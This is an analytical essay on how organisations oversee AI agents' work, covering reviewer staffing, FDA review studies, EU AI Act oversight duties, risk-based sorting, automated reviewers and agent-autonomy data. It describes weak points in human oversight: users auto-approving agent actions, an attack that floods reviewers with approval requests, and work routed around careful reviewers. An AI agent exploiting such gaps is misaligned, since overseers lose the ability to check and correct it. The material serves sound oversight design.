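Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people have to learn the project from those already working on it, somebody has to divide the work again, and there are more people to coordinate. Growing a team from 12 to 15 people increases the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other from 66 to 105.

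Review teams also lose time to training. Suppose the invented company hires three people, and each of them takes up two hours of an experienced reviewer's day for six weeks. The time available for reviews falls from 72 hours a day to 66, and the reviews take 64. Utilisation rises to 0.97, and the average wait rises to about an hour. With four trainees, there would be no spare time. Hiring to shorten a queue can therefore lengthen it during training.

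But Brooks was writing about projects with a delivery date, which may arrive before new people have made up for the time spent training them. A review queue has no delivery date. The three trainees take 180 hours from reviewing over six weeks and then add 18 hours a day, so they make up the lost time in ten working days. Coordination also matters less, because one refund rarely depends on another. It matters more for code, where two changes that are each harmless can cause a fault together, so their reviewers need to know about both. Brooks's law is thus a good reason to hire before the team is at capacity and to train a few people at a time, but a weak reason not to hire at all.

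### What extra staff did for US drug review

Studies that measure the effect of hiring AI reviewers are hard to find, but economists and political scientists have for decades studied a comparable case, drug review at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA must approve a new drug before a company may sell it in the United States. By the early 1990s, approvals were slow because the agency lacked staff. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which requires drug companies to pay fees towards the cost of review. In return, the FDA agreed to review deadlines.

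Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 FDA drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money the FDA had for staff seemed to matter much more than its source. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), larger federal budgets had been quickly increasing the number of reviewers for about five years before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), and the researchers credited the faster approvals to this long increase. Mark Fendrick, one of the study's senior authors, said, "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people."

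Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, gave the Act itself more credit. They used 662 approvals to estimate what would have happened without it. Between 1991 and 2002 the average approval time fell from 24.2 months to 14.2. If the earlier trend had continued, they calculated, it would have fallen only to 20.4, so the Act accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. (Their abstract calls the drop from 24.2 to 20.4 months a 6% reduction, but it is about 16%.)

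The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Act paid for staff and also introduced deadlines. Some of its effect may come from hiring, but an estimate for the Act as a whole can't separate that from the effect of the deadlines. The studies agree that approvals became much faster while the number of reviewers grew, but differ on what would have happened if Congress had provided the money without the deadlines.

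Berndt and colleagues also found that the FDA answered far more applications on time than it approved. The first deadlines required the agency to act on 90% of standard applications within twelve months, and it generally met them, but only 14% of standard drugs had approval by then. The agency can meet a deadline by sending the company a list of deficiencies, which the company must correct before waiting again. A review team that measures only the time to its first answer can also appear to be on schedule while its items go back and forth.

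### Deadlines and drug safety

Daniel Carpenter, who had led the staffing study, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to cause serious problems later. Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008) gave the original figures: companies withdrew such drugs 5.5 times as often, and the drugs were 4.4 times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

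The FDA disputed the analysis and found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged mistakes, said that the FDA's own records also contained errors, and maintained his conclusion. In the revised data, the FDA had approved 88 drugs close to a deadline, and 15% of them had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few approvals from one group to the other could change the ratios a lot.

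Reviewers may also leave doubtful cases until last, in which case the drugs approved just before a deadline would have been riskier anyway. The researchers looked for signs of this and, according to Harvard Magazine, found that these drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind, to have gone before an advisory committee or to treat a condition that often puts people in hospital. These checks help, but they can't detect doubts that reviewers kept to themselves.

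In a longer study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012) again found that decisions pile up just before deadlines and that the drugs decided on then have more safety problems afterwards. They suggest that hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions, including those about labels and how to warn doctors of risks. They say an agency might accept this because everyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. They acknowledge that deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner.

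The link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible but not proven, since nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. The link is not evidence against hiring. In Psychiatric Times, the 2008 researchers argue that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would keep reviews as fast without the added danger.

### How far the comparison holds

Drug review resembles AI review in that experts judge work from someone who wants approval, submissions wait in a queue, and many come back after a correction. The evidence therefore supports the general claim that adding reviewers can shorten waits substantially, even where the work needs expertise.

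The numbers from drug review don't apply directly to reviewing an AI agent's work. Reviewing a drug application takes months, while reviewing a refund takes minutes. Faster approval is also slow to bring in more drug applications, because each one depends on years of trials, but an agent can submit more items the same afternoon. New reviewers of an agent's work may therefore face a larger queue than the one the company hired them to clear. Errors in drug review are also easier to discover, since doctors report side effects after a drug goes on sale, whereas a wrongly approved supplier payment may never be noticed.

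The findings on deadlines are the more useful warning, because a company that hires reviewers often promises faster answers at the same time, such as a decision on every item within two hours. Such a company should check whether reviewers miss more faults in the items they approve just before the limit. If they do, extending the limit would probably help more than asking reviewers to be more careful.

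### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

For some systems, the law limits a company's choice between adding reviewers and redesigning the work. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Refunds and supplier payments probably fall outside these categories.

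Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely.

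According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents certain serious risks.

Neither article sets a minimum time per item, and for most high-risk systems neither sets a number of reviewers. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company may therefore hire reviewers, redesign the work or do both. But it would be hard to argue that a reviewer given two minutes for a case that takes sixteen has the necessary support, or can interpret the output correctly. Reviewers must also have authority, and one who can only pass objections to a manager can't stop anything while that manager is away.

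These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the postponement left the underlying obligations unchanged.

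Article 14 requires at least two people to check each remote biometric identification, which means recognising someone at a distance, for example by their face. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must separately verify and confirm the identification before the deployer may act on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

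Under the recital that explains the rule, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the person operating the system. An automatic record of the two verifications in the system's log can be enough.

Even so, the rule roughly doubles the reviewing that each identification needs. If 30 identifications arrived an hour and each verification took 16 minutes, the load would be 16 hours of work per hour instead of 8, and the deployer would need at least 17 people on duty instead of 9. Better evidence could shorten each verification, and better software could reduce the number of false matches. But the Act requires two natural persons, so a deployer can't replace either of them with an automated reviewer, however accurate.

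## Deciding which items a person must review

Where the law doesn't require a person to check every item, a company can also relieve its reviewers by sending them fewer items, but it may exempt the wrong ones. To choose well, it needs to know how likely each kind of item is to be faulty, how much harm a fault would do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and how much experience it has with that kind.

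### Sorting items by risk

The likelihood and harm of an error determine whether an item is worth a reviewer's time, and reversibility mostly determines when the review should happen. If the company can cancel a store credit for a week after issuing it, the agent can issue the credit without waiting and a reviewer can check it the next day. A bank transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, so a review helps only before the money is sent.

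The company can trust its estimates of the fault rate less when the work is new. When agents begin paying a new type of invoice, for example, the company has no record to base an estimate on, so people should review every invoice of that type until it has one.

| Treatment | Suitable items | Example from the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Harm would be large or hard to undo, or the kind of item is new | First payment to a new supplier |
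| Review afterwards | Faults are fairly common, but the company can still reverse them | Store credit for a damaged product |
| Random sampling | Faults are rare and do little harm | Refund of less than $50 |
| No individual review | People have already checked the fixed rule that produces every item | Automatic refund of a delivery fee when a parcel is late |

Software can apply such classes as an ordered list of rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks dangerous actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person, so a person reviews any action that nobody foresaw. The number of classes is a compromise, because coarse classes delay safe actions and very fine ones take a lot of work to maintain.

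*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Meta uses on a large scale to rank code changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in software already in use. AI-generated changes from approved sources can skip human review, after automated checks, if they rank among the safest 50%. The limit is the safest 20% for other automated sources and normally the safest 5% for human authors.

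A source of AI-generated changes also needs a good record. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no incidents, and engineers must have rejected or reverted few of them. The source must also have produced enough changes for this record to be reliable. When changes follow a completely fixed procedure, engineers check the procedure once instead of checking every change it produces.

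The system has released more than 331,000 changes. Engineers reverted them a third as often as other changes, and the released changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. This is good evidence that the sorting works, but it doesn't show that skipping human review is harmless, because the system is designed to pick the safest changes. Human reviewers might have caught some of the remaining faults.

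### When a review is worth its cost

The company can calculate whether to review an item from four quantities: the probability that it is faulty (p), the catch rate (c), the loss that catching the fault would avoid (L) and the cost of the review (k). Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays k and still suffers the faults that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is k + p × (1 − c) × L. The review is worthwhile when it makes the total smaller, which is when

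p × c × L > k

or, equivalently, when p is greater than k/(c × L).

Suppose a reviewer in the invented company costs $60 an hour, so a 16-minute review costs $16. If reviewers catch 70% of faults and a fault costs $2,000, the threshold for review is 16/(0.7 × 2,000), or 1.14%. People should review any item with more than about a one in 88 chance of being faulty.

But reviewing one item also makes others wait. With nine reviewers on duty and 30 items arriving an hour, the Erlang C formula implies that one more item an hour adds about three hours of waiting in total. If an hour's delay costs the company $4, that wait adds about $12 to the cost of the review. The full cost is then $28, and the threshold rises to 2%. When only 27 items arrive an hour, an extra item adds about 43 minutes of waiting and the threshold is 1.3%. The company should therefore review more when the queue is short and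 less when it is long. It should make this change openly, because busy reviewers may otherwise become more lenient without telling anyone.

The 240 daily items, 12 of them faulty, might break down as follows, again in invented figures:

| Kind of item | Items a day | Faulty items | Loss per fault | Expected saving from one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier payments | 40 | 4 | $5,000 | $350.00 |
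| Larger refunds | 100 | 7 | $600 | $29.40 |
| Refunds under $50 | 100 | 1 | $40 | $0.28 |

Supplier payments are clearly worth reviewing and small refunds are not. Larger refunds are barely worth reviewing at $28 a review. But exempting small refunds cuts arrivals to 17.5 items an hour, which almost eliminates the queue and lowers the cost of a review to just over $16. The company should therefore exempt the clearest cases first, then recalculate the cost of a review before deciding on the rest.

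Exempting the small refunds from review would free almost 27 first-line hours a day, but it would save the specialists little time, since small refunds rarely need an exception.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) develop a similar rule for social media posts. Their algorithm sends a post to a person only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to software exceeds the expected loss from delaying other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. They criticise the usual fixed thresholds, partly because the numbers of posts and available reviewers change during the day.

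They also object that a fixed threshold usually depends only on the average harm of a type of post. If nearly every post of one type is slightly harmful, software can remove them all and a reviewer has little to correct. A type that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible gives the reviewer much more to correct, even if its average is further from the borderline. Their results come from mathematical proofs and simulations that assume a reviewer always recognises harm.

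The catch rate can matter as much as the fault rate. If forged invoices look so convincing that reviewers catch only 5% of them, the threshold for a $2,000 loss is 16% even without congestion. The company would do better to give reviewers the evidence they need to recognise forgeries than to send them more invoices.

### Why the unreviewed items need a random sample

Suppose the invented company's agents start paying 100 routine invoices a day. A wrong payment would cost $2,000, but the company thinks only 0.5% of the invoices are faulty. That is below the 1.14% threshold, so it exempts them from review. If the true rate is 5%, the company's review records won't show it, because reviewers will find faults only in the items they still review. The sorting will look as if it works perfectly.

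A random sample can expose the mistake. Checking five of these invoices a day takes reviewers 80 minutes and covers 100 invoices in twenty working days. If 5% of the invoices have faults and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty ones they check, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% have faults, the chance is about 30%, so a single fault is only weak evidence of the higher rate, but three or four would be a strong reason to start reviewing the invoices again.

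If 100 sampled invoices contain no faults, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as 4%. Reviewers would need to find about 370 faultless invoices in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.14%, which would take 75 working days at five a day. It makes sense to sample heavily when a class is newly exempt and to reduce the sample as clean results accumulate.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers pick the invoices that look odd, they will probably find more faults, but they can't use those invoices to estimate the overall fault rate, and they will miss faults in invoices that look ordinary. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm addresses a related problem by sending some posts to human reviewers mainly because their answers will improve later decisions. It allows only one such post to wait for review at a time, so that these posts don't take up too much of the reviewers' time.

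Testing software only on known faults can give a misleading picture of how well it picks items for review. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Testing only on the cancers that screening found would have made the software look better than it was and suggested an improvement that didn't extend to interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening, so even the best sorting of images might not have caught them all.

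### Unknown probabilities and very large losses

The review rule is least reliable for very rare, very expensive faults, because the company can learn how often they occur only by waiting for the losses. Suppose a fault would cost $1 million and reviewers would catch it 70% of the time. If one item in 10,000 has the fault, a review saves $70 on average and is worth doing, but if the rate is one in 100,000, it saves only $7 and is not worth doing. At 240 items a day, the fault would occur about every two months at the first rate and about every 19 months at the second.

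A simpler rule avoids having to estimate the probability of a disaster, which is harder than checking whether a payment exceeds $10,000. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must ask a person before any irreversible action and before any action above a spending limit, however likely it is to succeed. It must also ask when its estimated chance of success is too low.

A rule that a person must approve every irreversible action may require few approvals. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent fleet that takes 10,000 actions a day would need 80 approvals a day. But Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and about half of them came from software engineering. A company whose agents mainly send payments would have a much higher share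 of irreversible actions.

Expected loss can also be a poor guide to which items need review when faults occur together. One wrong instruction can make an agent issue hundreds of mistaken refunds, each too small to justify a review. A limit on the agent's total daily refunds would contain the damage. Customers may also discover that refunds under $50 go through unchecked and start asking for $49, so the fault rate that justified the exemption no longer holds.

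Sending every doubtful item to a person is not always the cautious choice. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that each approval request uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention, and that people disagree about which actions are risky. He also models an attack that floods the reviewer with requests. His results come from a model and he has not yet tested them on people, but an attacker who could trigger hundreds of requests would have an obvious reason to try.

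### MASAI, a randomised trial of sorting

Breast-cancer screening provides unusually strong evidence on sorting items for review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with a process in which software scored the images first. One radiologist read those with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

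In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two processes between April 2021 and December 2022. They later excluded 19. The main question was whether the new process would lead to more interval cancers, and they had decided in advance that an increase of 20% or more would be unacceptable.

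| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its 20% limit, but it did not establish that interval cancers became rarer. Sánchez notes that the trial also didn't measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the discovery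 of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

The trial supports the idea that reviewers can do much less work without missing more, if the reviews they skip are of low-risk items. It can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, because the radiologists also saw the software's marks. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial is evidence for reducing two reviews to one, a much smaller step than reducing one to none.

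An earlier paper, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, simulated the larger step of having no radiologist read the images with low scores. One threshold cut the reading by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers that radiologists could otherwise have found. A more cautious threshold excluded only 1% but cut the reading by just 17%.

Choosing which items a person must review is harder for AI agents' work than for mammograms. Screening programmes ask the same question about similar images, know roughly how common cancer is, and eventually learn about many of the cases they missed. The work of AI agents changes whenever a company gives them a new task or installs a new model. Fraudsters, unlike tumours, adapt to the rules, and a wrong payment may never be discovered.

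Some evidence from medicine suggests that results from image reading don't carry over to more open-ended work. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested GPT-4 as an aid to doctors, not as a way to sort cases, so this evidence is only indirect. Still, refunds under a fixed policy are probably more like mammograms than legal drafts are.

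A company can also run its own small trial. It could randomly send half of its supposedly low-risk items to normal review and exempt the other half, then compare the losses that emerge over the following months.

### Do experienced users watch their agents?

Users of AI agents often decide for themselves what to review. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

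Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions to intervening. New users can refuse an action when the agent asks, so they seldom need to interrupt. The company concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require them to approve every action. It sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Alternatively, users may become complacent and turn off approval requests after hundreds of approvals without trouble. The Decoder notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps proceed without intervening. That is weak evidence of complacency by itself, since most steps may need no intervention, and the rise in interruptions suggests that at least some users are watching.

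People interrupt agents for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user had enough help to continue alone. More interruptions could therefore mean more impatience as well as more vigilance.

Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Everyone starts with manual approval by default, so users can only move towards more automation. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The analysis of automatic approval covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

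The two interpretations could both be right, for different users or for the same user at different times of day. To decide between them, researchers would need to know how often users stop an agent that is about to do something harmful. They could measure this with seeded faults, but not by counting interruptions.

Anthropic found that among customers who build their own agents on its models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. This casts some doubt on the idea that people save their attention for the cases that need it most. Complex tasks aren't always more dangerous, and checking every step is less practical when there are many. Even so, a company that sorted its items by risk would probably want more human involvement in writing a compiler than in changing one line of code.

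Anthropic acknowledges that the study's findings may not hold outside software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs can check code automatically and errors in code surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified person. Users also need enough time to intervene. They can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but not halfway through a payment that takes a second.

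### Limiting how much the agents submit

A company can also limit how many items enter the queue. Suppose 20 agents at the invented company each submit 12 items a day. The specialists can review 192 a day, so the company could run only 16 agents until it fixes the shortage.

A more flexible limit would stop an agent from starting new work while three of its items are awaiting a decision. With 20 agents, there would be at most 60 unfinished items. If the process completes 192 items in an eight-hour day, or 24 an hour, Little's law implies that they take at most two and a half hours on average. When reviewers fall behind, the agents slow down automatically. Some customers' requests will then wait for an agent to start them, and the company should measure that queue too.

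Adams and colleagues report that Meta limits how many changes each source of AI-generated code can release in a day without human review. The most trusted sources can release up to 2,000.

The company could also charge departments for review. If a review costs $28 when the queue is busy, the department whose agent submitted the item could be charged that amount. Departments would then have a reason to stop their agents from making pointless proposals, but also a reason to label risky items as safe, so someone outside the department should assign the risk class. A flat charge per item would encourage departments to combine ten payments into one item, so the charge should reflect the expected handling time.

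Naito (2026) explains in *Flow-by-Flow* why limits may be necessary in the long run. If the load on reviewers grows by 30% a year and their capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. Sorting items by risk, like hiring, is a one-time gain that only postpones overload unless growth also slows.

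Naito's proposal is for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. It has three parts:

- A score estimates how much work a submission will cause from features that a computer can count, such as its pages and references. The score multiplies the amounts by which these features exceed those of a typical past submission.
- A cap limits the time that reviewers spend, for example to 100 hours a week. Unfinished submissions wait until the next week.
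- People who submit too much, or whose submission scores too highly, must pay an extra cost in their own time.

In Naito's example, submitters would wait at an office that checks their identity. If the basic wait were two hours, a submission that scored eight times the limit would require a sixteen-hour wait. Naito uses waiting time instead of a fee because a fee that deterred a rich company would exclude many other people. A company could still hire people to wait, though. Naito uses this version to show that an institution can limit submissions without judging their content or using reviewers' time. He doesn't recommend it, and he hopes somebody will find a less burdensome way.

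He simulated how long the proposal would postpone overload compared with only hiring, training and equipping reviewers. The median gain was three years, but most simulations showed no gain if people learned to get around the score within about six years. He chose the ranges for growth rates and other inputs himself, so these numbers aren't forecasts. The more dependable part of the proposal was a limit on submissions per person, like the two a month that the preprint server arXiv introduced in 2026.

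The ethical problems are considerable, and Naito discusses them at length. Waiting is harder for people with disabilities, those who live far from an office and applicants in poor countries. Identity checks create personal data. A person with a legitimately complex case waits longer than one with a simple case, and the score can overestimate the work involved. Delay can defeat the purpose of an urgent application, and access to a court is a right that an institution can't ration like space in a journal. Naito suggests waivers for hardship, exemptions for urgent proceedings, a maximum wait and credits for people whose score was too high. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the harms in any particular field.

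A company that runs its own agents doesn't need identity checks or waiting rooms, because it can run fewer agents. But some of the same objections apply when the items affect customers. If the invented company caps its refund agents, customers wait longer for their money, and charging departments by handling time gives those departments a reason to neglect customers with complicated cases.

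## Using automated reviewers before or instead of people

A company can have an automated reviewer do some of the checking instead of limiting what its agents submit, so that the agents keep working at full speed. How much time this saves people, and who is responsible when a fault gets through, depends on what the company allows the software to decide.

### Comment, select or approve

In the most cautious arrangement, software comments on each item, but a person still makes every decision and remains responsible for the items they approve. People in the invented company would still open all 240 items a day and would also have to read the comments, so their load falls only if the comments save more time than they take to check. If checking the comments takes two minutes per item and saves five, handling time drops from 16 minutes to 13, and first-line work from 64 hours a day to 52. If the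 comments are long or often wrong, the load goes up.

Software can also select which items a person reviews and let the rest through, which can save most of the reviewing time. Reviewers can reasonably answer only for the items they see, so whoever chose the software and set its threshold is responsible for the others.

If software approves items such as payments alone, people spend time on them only in occasional audits. Nobody decides on each payment, so the manager who allowed that kind of payment to skip human review is responsible. The company should name this manager in advance. Otherwise, after a bad payment, the department that runs the agent and the team that maintains the automated reviewer can each blame the other.

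Organisations disagree about the last arrangement. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code. Debian, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, and OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, require a person to review every change. A company can assign a different arrangement to each risk class.

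### Whether comments relieve reviewers

Newman and colleagues studied code review at a large multinational software company where developers have wide access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review.

Of those who used AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who had never used it. This suggests that a manager shouldn't expect AI comments alone to clear a queue. It doesn't show that the comments slow people down, because the interviews suggest that being overloaded leads reviewers to turn to AI.

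The survey also asked how often people ran into particular problems:

| Problem | Share who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed important issues | 54% |
| AI comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Reviewers worried that they had relied on AI and reviewed too little themselves | 46% |
| The author of the change did not engage with the AI comments | 45% |
| AI comments were inaccurate | 35% |
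| AI comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

The survey responses are developers' impressions, and developers can only report missed issues that somebody eventually noticed. The response rate was 9%, so developers with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Still, an automated reviewer that often misses important issues is safer as an assistant to human reviewers than as the only reviewer.

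The interviews show that responsibility can be unclear even when a person makes the decision. One developer avoided running AI on colleagues' changes because that would mean taking responsibility for verifying everything it produced. Another said authors who saw AI comments concluded no human had looked at the change. A third described authors introducing new problems by following comments that sounded sensible but were wrong. A company that adds automated comments therefore needs a rule about who must check and answer them.

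The developers gave especially high ratings to having the author or an AI tool check a change before any human reviewer sees it. In the invented company, an agent would have to deal with the comments from this check before its item could enter the queue. This moves work away from the reviewers instead of giving them more to read. However, the ratings are opinions, and the researchers didn't measure whether the practice reduced faults or review time.

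### A company where automated review overtook human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company as it moved much of its review to software. The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a code change that a developer submits for review.

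The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They first estimated how much AI had increased output. They compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday or the new target. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences, where "staggered" means that developers started using AI at different times. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early users had already been far more productive.

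The method measures the effect of AI only if the developers who adopted it would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption. But if eager developers changed their working habits in the same month they started using AI, the estimate would include the effects of both changes.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. The main estimate is that a developer at the April 2026 level of use produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as before. The average for all active developers rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but that figure includes changes that affected users and non-users alike. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect over all the months after adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical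 method, and not all are statistically significant.

The number of reviewers did not keep pace with the number of pull requests:

| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with at least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
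| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. People reviewed about 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, and the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. The number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. (These counts are approximate because the percentages and the volumes may not start from exactly the same months.) Hiring or reassigning reviewers added human review, but far too little to cover the new work.

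Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Most of the extra human review therefore left no record of what the reviewer had considered, although a silent approval may still follow a careful reading.

At the end of the period, human and automated review coverage added up to 152%, so at least 52% of pull requests received both kinds. Software alone reviewed between 16% and 32%. The company therefore mostly used software alongside people, although late in the period it also began to approve some changes automatically.

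### What the company gained and what it may have lost

Letting changes bypass human reviewers shortened the overall delay. The time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. But for changes on which a person had commented, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. As He and colleagues explain, the company kept up by routing work around its careful reviewers, who hadn't become any faster. A manager who looked only at the average delay would think the review problem had gone away.

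AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. These are correlations, and developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to review in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The company also applied the "AI-authored" label itself. The delay might be an underestimate, because automatic approval sped up many AI-authored changes near the end.

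The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-authored change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

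Even so, He and colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they don't conclude that quality was unchanged. A stable merge rate is weak evidence of stable quality once review has become more lenient. The share of reversals can fall because there are more pull requests, even though each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. The measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, failures in software already in use, and code that will be hard to maintain.

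The study's causal claims are based only on its comparison of developers before and after they adopted AI. That comparison supports the conclusion that adopting AI increased output, and it shows no rise in the share of reversals. The further gain associated with accumulated use may not be causal, because productive developers also use AI more. Review coverage changed at the company too, but there was no comparison company to show what would have happened otherwise. Because the company encouraged its developers to use AI and didn't limit their use, its increase in output is probably larger than most companies should expect.

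### Review coverage in open-source projects

Review coverage has held up better in a much larger group of open-source projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They excluded accounts that submit changes in bulk from the main comparison and examined them separately.

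| Changes merged in June 2026 | Every change counts equally | Weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| With detected AI use | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Without detected AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% |

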